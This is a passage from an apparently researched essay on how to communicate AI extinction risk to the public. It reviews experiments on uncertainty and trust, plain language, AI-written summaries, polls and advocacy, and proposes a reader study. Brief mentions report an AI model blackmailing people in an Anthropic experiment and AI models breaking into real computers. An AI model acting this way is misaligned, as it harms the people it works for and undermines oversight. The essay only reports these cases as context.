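Based on this experiment alone, the small fall in trust from 4.52 to 4.31 could be due to chance. But when van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, they found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number, and the sentence lowered it more than three times as much. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number, while the sentence lowered it a little.

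Some of this loss of trust is justified. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people who took the unemployment figure for an exact count ought to trust it less once they learn it is an estimate. The stronger reaction to the sentence is also understandable, because "somewhat higher or lower" could mean ten thousand people or half a million, and the reader can't tell which.

When van der Bles and colleagues wrote that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000", readers thought the number no more uncertain than when "estimated" was left out. Researchers who add only that word to a forecast probably haven't conveyed their doubt to readers.

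Readers also paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. In the second experiment, some saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. In the third, a range from 17,000 to 215,000 around the fall of 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, although the top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. People seem to notice that there is a range without being able to judge whether it is wide. A text about AI risk that gives estimates "from 10% or less to more than 90%" may therefore need to explain what the range means, for example that experts disagree about whether disaster is likely.

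The results held up on a more divisive subject, migration to Britain, where people who disliked immigration reacted to the uncertainty much as people who welcomed it did. In October 2019 the BBC let the researchers vary a real article on its website. Some visitors read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, others to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered the questions, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians, just as much. These were volunteers who already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up during the pandemic, tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust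 in its source.

### Plain language and understanding

Many scientists find it hard to write plainly even when they try. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists for a summary that non-specialists can follow, alongside the usual abstract. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) compared the two for 34,584 papers. On a standard readability scale, where plain English scores 60 or more, the abstracts averaged 12.5 and the summaries 13.0. He then had the AI model GPT-4 summarize 800 of the abstracts, and its summaries averaged 17.6. So when a scientist reports that a claim could not be made any plainer, it may still be possible to make it much plainer.

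Markowitz gave 250 Americans five summaries each, drawn from 20 papers for which the AI-written summary used far more common words than the scientists' own. Participants explained the main findings in their own words more accurately after reading the simple versions, although their answers to a multiple-choice question did not differ clearly. They also rated the scientists' intelligence slightly lower after the simple summaries (5.07 out of 7) than after the complex ones (5.24). An earlier experiment with 274 people had found a similar drop, along with a rise in trust from 4.42 to 4.70, but the rise in trust did not reappear reliably in the later experiment, which used more texts. Plain writing may therefore make scientists seem slightly less intelligent, but the improvement in readers' understanding seems worth that.

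This comes close to a reader test, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that two AI models marked the explanations. They did not always agree, and one of them, GPT-4, had written the simple summaries. The second, more serious weakness is that Markowitz did not have experts check those summaries against the papers. If GPT-4 had dropped an important qualifier, a reader could have repeated the distorted version and still received a good mark.

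In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and medical articles, written by ten AI models, made broader claims than their sources. A summary could do this by leaving out the numbers or the group studied, by turning a past result into a general claim in the present tense, or by turning a finding into advice. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The AI summary called it an effective and safe treatment for them.

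Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' conclusions did not differ significantly in breadth from those of the originals. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 100 expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research for doctors, with the full articles. They found no significant increase in broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the expert summaries. Experts can evidently shorten a medical paper drastically without inflating its claims. But they were writing for other doctors and could keep the technical terms, so we don't know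 whether they would have done as well in plain words.

The clearest drawback of plain language is that it can make readers overconfident in their own judgement. Scharrer and colleagues gave non-experts arguments for causal claims about medical questions. One version contained many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. The question was equally complex in both, and judging the answer reliably would have taken expertise. According to *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, people who read the easy version agreed more with the claim, felt surer of their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, a 2025 study of animated summaries, lists several other experiments with the same pattern.

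The increase in agreement may be partly reasonable, because people have little reason to accept an argument they can't follow. The loss of interest in expert advice is harder to defend. It somewhat supports the argument that easy texts create false confidence, though these experiments can't show that the same thing happens when a plain text says that experts disagree. Readers of such a text at least know that one persuasive argument hasn't settled the matter.

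### Advocacy and credibility

Some researchers who believe that AI could kill everyone keep quiet because they expect to lose credibility. Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer, though it concerns candour more than simplicity. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts. Hardly anyone had previously tested how audiences react to concrete examples of advocacy, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the study's researchers.

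The experiment had 1,235 participants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. It fell only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants. We can't tell from one such post whether readers disliked a scientist taking sides on a controversial policy or disliked nuclear power.

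*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" to speak without thinking about the consequences. A single post by an invented scientist is also a mild test compared with a long public campaign. For AI researchers, the result weakens the general excuse that scientists must stay out of policy, but it doesn't show whether the public would treat a call to ban superintelligence like Wilson's accepted recommendation or like his nuclear one.

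### Guessing what will persuade

Many arguments about tone rest on somebody's confidence that they know how the public will react. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict how well 172 messages on 21 political issues would persuade voters. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

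Expertise did help a little in a narrower study. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effects.

These results should lower our trust equally in the commenter who wants campaigners to frighten people first and hedge later, and in the researcher who is certain that the public can't cope with a probability. Both are predicting how an audience will react, and professionals often get such predictions wrong. Testing two versions of a message on a few hundred people would be better evidence than either person's instinct. The test would have to measure what readers understood as well as whether they were persuaded, since Broockman and colleagues asked the professionals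 to predict only persuasion.

### Why extinction risk may be different

Most of these experiments used health findings or official statistics rather than AI risk, and the difference matters most for uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how many people are unemployed, but in principle somebody could count them. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the future, and cite evidence that people intuitively do the same. The unemployment range also comes from an established method for estimating error, whereas a range of expert opinions on extinction does not, because there are no past cases to check the opinions against.

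Because of this, applying the most useful result of the trust experiments could mislead the public. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that numbers protect trust because they look precise, which makes admitting uncertainty seem less like incompetence. If so, a researcher who writes "between 5% and 20%" may keep the public's trust by making a guess look like a measurement. For a forecast of something that has never happened, the accurate words may be ones that reduce trust, such as "nobody has a reliable way to work this out". Accuracy would then conflict with trust, even though the accurate words are plain.

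Climate researchers also have the advantage of knowing what a correct belief would be. Nearly all climate scientists are convinced that humans are changing the climate, and Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that stating the level of agreement as a number led Americans to give higher estimates of it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that such messages also raised estimates among people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists. The messages made people more accurate because the public had underestimated the agreement. Experts have no such agreement about extinction risk, but researchers can still check whether readers know this and know what condition the forecast depends on.

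The speakers also differ. Visitors to the BBC's website were judging government statisticians, who have little to gain from a higher or lower unemployment figure, whereas many of the people who explain AI risk work for companies that sell AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. Political ideology mattered less for these views than for views of climate science. A suspicious audience might take a caveat for evasion, or might be impressed that a company's employee admits to any danger.

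The findings on attention are probably the ones that apply best to AI risk. If the topic affects interest far more than a caveat does, a story about the possible death of everyone can include a sentence of doubt and still hold readers' interest. It is less clear whether readers would remember the doubt later. Bott and colleagues questioned people straight after they had read each story, and note that readers soon forget all but the gist. Forgetting may matter more with AI, because a voter may have to remember for years that a warning was conditional, whereas a patient may act on a health story within days.

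## What the public takes from messages about AI risk

Researchers have tested messages about AI on more than 13,000 people, usually to find out whether the messages made them more worried or more willing to support regulation. Hardly anyone has checked what readers thought the messages meant.

Understanding, concern and support for a policy don't always go together. Someone may be terrified because they think the assistant on their phone is about to turn on them. Someone else may understand the argument, take it seriously and still oppose regulation because they expect governments to make matters worse. People can also expect AI to surpass them without worrying much about it. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, cites a 2023 survey in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, while 72% worried little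 or not at all about AI risks. At least 39% therefore held both views.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Some of the best evidence on what people understand comes from those who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed that preventing extinction by AI belongs "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war as a worldwide priority, and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who said no into categories, and one answer could count in several.

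| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many objected to the comparison with war and pandemics. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Some of them probably took "alongside" to mean "as bad as", a mistake also found in some headlines. Others may have understood the statement but thought that only dangers as bad as nuclear war should be global priorities. A one-sentence answer rarely shows which objection the person had. Rethink Priorities points out that both groups might still support action on AI.

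The answers about control show clearer misunderstandings. Several people wrote that AI can only do what humans program it to do, which is wrong about systems that developers train rather than program. One person didn't see why somebody couldn't just shut off the computer. A writer could answer both points in a few plain sentences, but the 2023 statement is too short to include them. The statement also gives no reason to act early, and many people thought it was enough to reply that AI couldn't cause extinction now.

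Even readers who follow the subject closely can miss a qualifier. A commenter on the survey took it to show that only 23% of people reject the idea of extinction from AI. David Moss, who wrote the report, replied that the 23% was a share of those who disagreed with the statement. That 23% is about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed.

Rethink Priorities did not categorise the answers of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. So we don't know whether supporters understood it any better than opponents did. People's stated reasons may also be rationalisations.

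### What raises concern

In a pilot study, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four explainers, each of which took about three minutes to read. Each explainer had 25 readers, five of them his friends or relatives and 20 from an online panel. One explainer compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Afterwards, 13 of its 25 readers (52%) said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 14 (56%) said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

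There was no comparison group, and Wilson asked people how the text had changed their views instead of measuring their views before and after. Someone who has just read a warning can easily guess the hoped-for answer, especially if a friend wrote the survey. Wilson says the effect size confirms that explainers have a moderate impact on concern, but the statistic he uses, Cohen's f, measures something else:

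f = √(F × 3/96) = √(1.67 × 3/96) ≈ 0.23

F comes from comparing the four texts with one another, and its degrees of freedom, 3 and 96, reflect the numbers of texts and readers. If all four texts had frightened readers equally, F would have been zero. The differences between the texts were small enough that they could be due to chance. The pilot does show that such tests are cheap, since the 80 panel members cost $125.71.

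*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did ask the audience at the Harvard book event the same questions before and after. It too lacked a comparison group, and Soares, who gave the talk, is one of its two authors. On a five-point scale, the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject became 0.8 points more confident in their estimates of the risk, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. None of the 15 lowered their estimate, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. An hour of talk and discussion is a weak basis for feeling much surer about a question that divides experts, though some extra confidence may be reasonable in someone who has just heard an argument for the first time.

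Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran much stronger experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and a comparison group that saw no headlines. The other participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

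In two of the three experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Present harms still scored higher for both capability and likelihood. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This suggests the headlines distracted them from those harms, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

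This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that the evidence doesn't show what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. Regulators with fixed budgets have to choose which dangers to address, unlike survey respondents, who can rate every danger highly.

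Writers also worry that human-like words such as "wants" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages about AI, written in either human-like or mechanical terms. The human-like version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanical version referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on losing control of AI, jobs or safety testing. Views shifted substantially in a separate group that read articles warning of catastrophe, so the experiment could detect a change.

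Saying that an AI "wants" something therefore probably won't change readers' opinions much in one sitting. The experiment didn't test whether readers take the word to mean conscious desire, the misunderstanding that could lower a reader's estimate of the risk tenfold. Hou and colleagues gave participants a comprehension test, but used it to exclude the 85 out of 900 who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. That made sense for their purpose, but those would be the most important people to include in a study of understanding.

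### Whether campaigners should avoid extinction

Extinction may be the wrong subject to start with if the aim is to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that the risk is real but advise campaigners to talk first about jobs and children. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs and children did best and extinction did worst.

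A ranking puts one theme last even if all six would move people to act. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could greatly lower its theme's score. A line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the score for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't check whether people understood the messages or later signed anything. They suggest that thoughts of death make people defensive and that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

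They also argued that three years of warnings had failed to build public pressure, and that concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% in various polls. Pollsters asked again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warning on resigning from Anthropic was in the news. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a figure very close to the earlier 60%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Different questions can easily produce a gap of that size, so neither figure shows a trend.

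YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The rise makes it hard to maintain Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be unable to engage with the idea of extinction. But the polls can't show that messages caused it, because AI models had also broken into real computers that summer. The rise also doesn't overturn the ranking, since Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

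Concern about AI didn't turn into support for every policy that campaigners want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it as some campaigners propose.

News reports on polls sometimes confuse believing in a risk with fearing it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity, but people can think that without being terrified. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is more careful, reporting that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

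A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but follows the advice to lead with jobs is also being less than candid, as Soares's companions were when they told an official about Iran. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release, that also reduce the larger danger. They admit that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

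### Specific warnings about chatbots

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults warnings about using chatbots for health information. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. Four other groups read cards that described particular risks, each with an example conversation. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about the general risks of AI, although both used health examples. Adding an explanation of why the risks arise made no clear difference.

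The cards made people more wary, but no more certain about when to rely on a chatbot. In their written comments, many said they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some also misunderstood the examples. One reader thought a card about privacy meant that the AI could look up a real person's medical records. In a study that measured only trust, this reader would have counted as a success, because false beliefs can lower trust too.

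People also judged the warnings by their own experience with AI. One participant thought the AI in the examples was much worse than any they had used. This may be a bigger problem for warnings about superintelligence, which nobody has used. In the survey on the extinction statement, someone whose phone couldn't reliably take dictation concluded that dangerous AI was a long way off. That is another reason for a plain text to say that no such AI exists yet.

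### Reach and retelling

These experiments showed people the message, but most of the public never sees it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Most of that difference probably comes from the audiences the creators already had, so it is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

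The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. It might have become popular anyway, and nobody knows how many viewers thought an AI had killed someone. If the new title made the difference, accuracy may have conflicted with getting attention, but it didn't conflict with simplicity, because both words are equally easy to understand.

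Some blunt statements about AI risk still include qualifiers. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Both "think" and "might" express doubt. He says people usually want to hear more, but a view count doesn't measure whether they would remember those two words.

Messages lose more when people retell them. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 AI professionals to study how people make sense of AI. One simply told her family that she sold data, which satisfied relatives who wanted to know that she had an income. When the interviewees discussed the morality of AI, they tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, but not both. If even professionals do this, a message that contains both will probably lose one of them as it spreads. However, the study didn't test what the public repeats.

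Anthis and colleagues also give an example of a warning that may have backfired. Sam Altman has described Yudkowsky, who wants to slow AI down, as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman very likely knew Yudkowsky's full argument and seems to have drawn a different conclusion from it, so more careful wording might not have prevented that.

### The missing study

None of these studies compares a technical and a plain version of the same claim about AI risk and then checks what readers believe. Such a study could use these three texts, each as the opening of an article of several hundred words in the same style:

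| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Technical | Conditional on the training of a superintelligent agent with methods similar to current ones, misalignment could result in extinction or irreversible human disempowerment. Expert credences range from 0.1 or less to more than 0.9, and no validated procedure exists for adjudicating between them. |
| Plain | If companies build AI far smarter than people with today's methods, it could take control for good, or even kill everyone. Some experts think this is almost certain. Others say the chance is 1 in 10 or less, and nobody has a reliable way to tell who is right. |
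| Blunt | If companies build AI smarter than people, it will kill us all. |

The researchers would randomly assign people to a version and give a fourth group an unrelated article. Readers should be free to stop at any time, because a text that people abandon doesn't inform them. Those who stop should still take the test.

In the reader test, people restate the claim in their own words, then say whether the AI it describes exists today, whether the danger depends on how companies build it, whether experts agree, and whether the experts' numbers are measurements or judgements. Supporters and critics of the trade-off claim agree on the correct answers in advance, and the markers don't know which version each person read. After the test, people say how worried they are and which policies they support. To check how well the claim is passed on, each reader also explains it to a newcomer, who takes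 the same test. Everyone takes the test again six weeks later.

The number of people needed depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose 50% of one group and 60% of another answer a question correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

If a third of the participants don't come back after six weeks, each group has to start with about 580 people, or 2,320 in all. Zhou and colleagues paid $6 for a session planned to last half an hour. At that rate, the first session would cost about $14,000, not counting the newcomers. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, plans to spend $100,000 a month on content about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so lack of money doesn't explain why nobody has run the study.

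Before a study begins, researchers who say their claims can't be put plainly and their critics should each predict in writing what share of each group will answer each question correctly. They should also agree on how large a difference counts, for example ten percentage points, because a study that finds no clear difference may have been too small to detect one.

| Result | What it would support |
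|---|---|
| The technical version leaves readers more accurate than the plain one, even counting those who stopped | The trade-off is real for this claim |
| The technical version does better only among people who finish it | Specialists need the technical version, and the public is better served by the plain one |
| The plain version does as well or better | The trade-off claim is false here |
| The plain version does as well at first, but worse after retelling or six weeks | Plain words can inform readers, but the accuracy doesn't last |
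| The blunt version causes the most concern and the most errors | Accuracy conflicts with alarm, which is no argument for technical wording |
| The blunt version leaves readers as accurate as the plain one | Campaigners are right that readers don't need the qualifiers |
| No version does better than the unrelated article | All three failed, and neither side has won |

Testing one claim wouldn't show whether the result holds for others, so the study should also use a claim without a probability, such as that developers can't yet reliably check what aims an AI has. People who think simplicity and correctness conflict only in some cases would predict that the plain version of this second claim does better.

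The written predictions matter most if the plain version succeeds. If researchers who expected it to fail then started using it, their mistake would have been an honest one. If they kept saying, without new evidence, that the claim can't be put plainly, critics would have good reason to call that an excuse. If the plain version failed, critics who had predicted success would have to drop that accusation for that claim.

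## Arguments that the trade-off is an excuse

No study has yet tested whether plain claims about AI risk mislead readers more than technical ones do. Without that evidence, critics of the trade-off claim ask who benefits when experts say a subject is too complex for the public. Sociologists were already asking this about science in the 1980s.

### Who decides what counts as distortion

Many people picture science communication as having two stages. Scientists first establish the facts, then journalists and teachers pass on simpler versions, which are harmless at best and wrong at worst. In a 1990 paper the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner called this the "dominant view" of popularisation and argued that it protects scientists' authority. Going by the reading notes in *Hilgartner. (1990) The dominant view of popularization* (2008), his argument runs roughly like this:

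1. Scientists simplify for one another all the time. Even a single paper may state a finding, then reword it and summarise it differently a few pages later.
2. Nothing marks the point where science ends and popularisation begins. The audience can't mark it, because there are many grades of expert. Precision is a matter of degree. Newness doesn't work either, because scientists accept a result as fact only after a good deal of testing and argument.
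3. So there is no clear line between acceptable simplification and distortion, and somebody has to judge each case.
4. Scientists usually do the judging, and they call something a distortion when it suits them.
5. The complaint that a text distorts science therefore helps scientists keep their authority over everyone else who talks about it.

Hilgartner adds that scientists can accuse non-experts of distortion even for accurately repeating what a scientist told them. For example, an expert might fault Engadget for its headline "on par with nuclear war", although the Center for AI Safety's own press release had made almost the same claim.

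The third step is the weakest, because a blurred line can still leave plenty of clear cases. Someone who takes "median 5%" to mean that 5% of AI researchers expect disaster has misread the survey, no matter who judges. The British findings on health news support half of Hilgartner's argument. Sumner and colleagues found most of the exaggeration in press releases that scientists approve, so scientists do seem relaxed about simplifications in their own favour. But anyone can check a release against its article without taking a scientist's word for it, which weakens the other half of his argument.

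An experiment could refute the fourth step. Researchers would show AI specialists plain sentences about AI risk, attribute each one at random to a colleague or a campaigner, and ask which sentences distort the evidence. If the attribution didn't affect their answers, and they objected to reassuring simplifications as often as to alarming ones, Hilgartner would be wrong about these specialists. The third step would fail if specialists, critics and members of the public mostly agreed on which texts had misled their readers. His argument would then apply only to borderline cases.

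Scholars in several disciplines have since questioned the same boundary, according to *Discourse Studies of Scientific Popularization*. But their doubts can't show that any particular complaint is an excuse.

### True descriptions that suit the speaker

An excuse can be true. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists describe their work to the public to set it apart from its rivals. One example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public money for science. He described science as useful and based on observable facts when he was competing with the Church. When competing with engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs without much apparent help from scientists, he described it as theoretical and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*.

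Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical. Tyndall's interests explain which side he mentioned. An AI safety researcher has a similar choice, since she can truthfully call extinction risk both grave and uncertain. If she tells funders only that it is grave and a regulator only that it is uncertain, both statements are true, but neither audience learns her full view.

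Gieryn's second example shows a problem with judging a trade-off claim by its motive. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists said they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their champion, George Combe, told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton replied that it was useless to put the question to an ignorant public that couldn't see the finer points. His reply is very close to the trade-off claim, and it suited the city's anatomists, who stood to lose status if phrenology became a science.

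Hamilton was right about phrenology, however. Combe held that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. When Hamilton's experiments suggested otherwise, Combe answered that phrenology was only an "estimative" science, so exact measurements didn't matter. Combe trusted the public, but he also used vague language to escape a test. Anyone who judged the dispute only by who gained from keeping the public out would have wrongly sided with Combe.

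### Silence as a form of lying

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused many of their colleagues in AI safety of lying about their beliefs. They argued that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others is lying, whatever the intention. They said that these colleagues privately thought all progress towards artificial general intelligence should already have stopped, but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a company may keep building more powerful AI as long as it meets certain safety conditions. A politician who heard only the public position would conclude that experts saw an acceptable way to carry on.

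A definition of lying that includes letting people keep a false belief is too broad. One commenter pointed out that he takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so most people who meet him believe something false about him, but few people would call that a lie. Silence is deceptive only if the speaker has a duty to raise the subject, as an adviser does when a government asks about the dangers of AI.

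The people they accused may also not have held the belief in question. Another commenter thought many of them expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. Someone who believes that can support scaling policies without hiding anything. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later made a similar charge against effective altruists, a movement that has funded much of AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that leading members had stated their fears openly, citing Holden Karnofsky, once a head of the funder Open Philanthropy, who had published an estimate of 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". An accusation against "many people" is hard to check and can be unfair to those who did speak up.

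The closest example to a trade-off claim comes from a US Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said that he didn't know, called it "a really difficult question", and went on to discuss measures that would help either way. One critic thought this misrepresented Matheny's real views, while another commenter thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Only Matheny knows whether it reflected his views. But a plain answer to a hard question can include a guess, and "I don't know, but my guess is about 1 in 20" would give a senator more information than "I don't know", whatever the number.

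### Does blunt speech work?

In his June 2025 essay, Soares accuses many colleagues of cowardice because they avoid stating their real fear, not because they speak politely. He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as serious and sensible if the speaker does. This is plausible, but his evidence is his own meetings and the praise for his book. Nobody has tested it by having speakers deliver the same words with and without embarrassment.

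Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens human extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He argued that politicians such as Ted Cruz, who worried that regulation would put the United States behind China, saw AI as an ordinary industry because nobody had told them otherwise. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. He also recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he says this memory could be hindsight.

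The same friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but cautioned that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. A commenter who had written a report in 2023 remembered fierce resistance to printing even the words "extinction" and "AGI", and thought things had since changed. If so, people who chose milder words in 2023 may have judged their audience correctly. But that judgment becomes an excuse if they keep relying on it for years without checking whether it still holds.

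Soares thinks specialists get so absorbed in whether the risk is 25% or more than 90% that they sound hesitant when an official asks how bad things look. Those who hold either view agree that companies are behaving recklessly, so they could say that first and leave the number for later. This simplification leaves out nothing essential for an official who only wants to know whether to take the subject seriously.

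A commenter on the 25% side replied that he couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without also saying how. He compared the slogan to the one used by Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime but had no control over what replaced it. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may fear a badly designed halt almost as much as the danger itself, so the number matters again once the official has to choose a policy.

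### ControlAI and the British lawmakers

Alfour returned to the subject in February 2026 with an essay about "the Spectre", his name for the AI safety community's habit of finding alternatives to telling the public and politicians about extinction risk. These alternatives include studying technical problems, joining the safety teams of AI companies, and working for think tanks that hardly ever mention extinction to policymakers. He says that no single person or group is behind the habit, and that the people involved believe the excuse, which feels to them like professionalism.

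Alfour's evidence comes from ControlAI, whose plan for approaching lawmakers he devised. Many experts had warned the group that it couldn't talk to politicians about superintelligence, extinction or binding regulation. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

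A commenter counted only 35 supporters on the list from the 650-member House of Commons, or about 5%. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a motion that February about protecting children from AI chatbots. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found just one, Ben Lake, who had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

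A lawmaker who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign the campaign statement. On extinction, it says only that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company leaders have called the risk a global priority, which is true whether or not the signer agrees with them. The statement itself warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation. Another commenter said that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they would have to be convinced before they passed a law that costs companies money.

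Alfour replied that he hadn't written a report on ControlAI's impact. His point was that experts had said politicians wouldn't listen, and that they had been wrong. On this narrow question his figures are good evidence. If everyone who signed had been briefed, as many as three-quarters of those briefed became supporters:

112 / 150 ≈ 0.75

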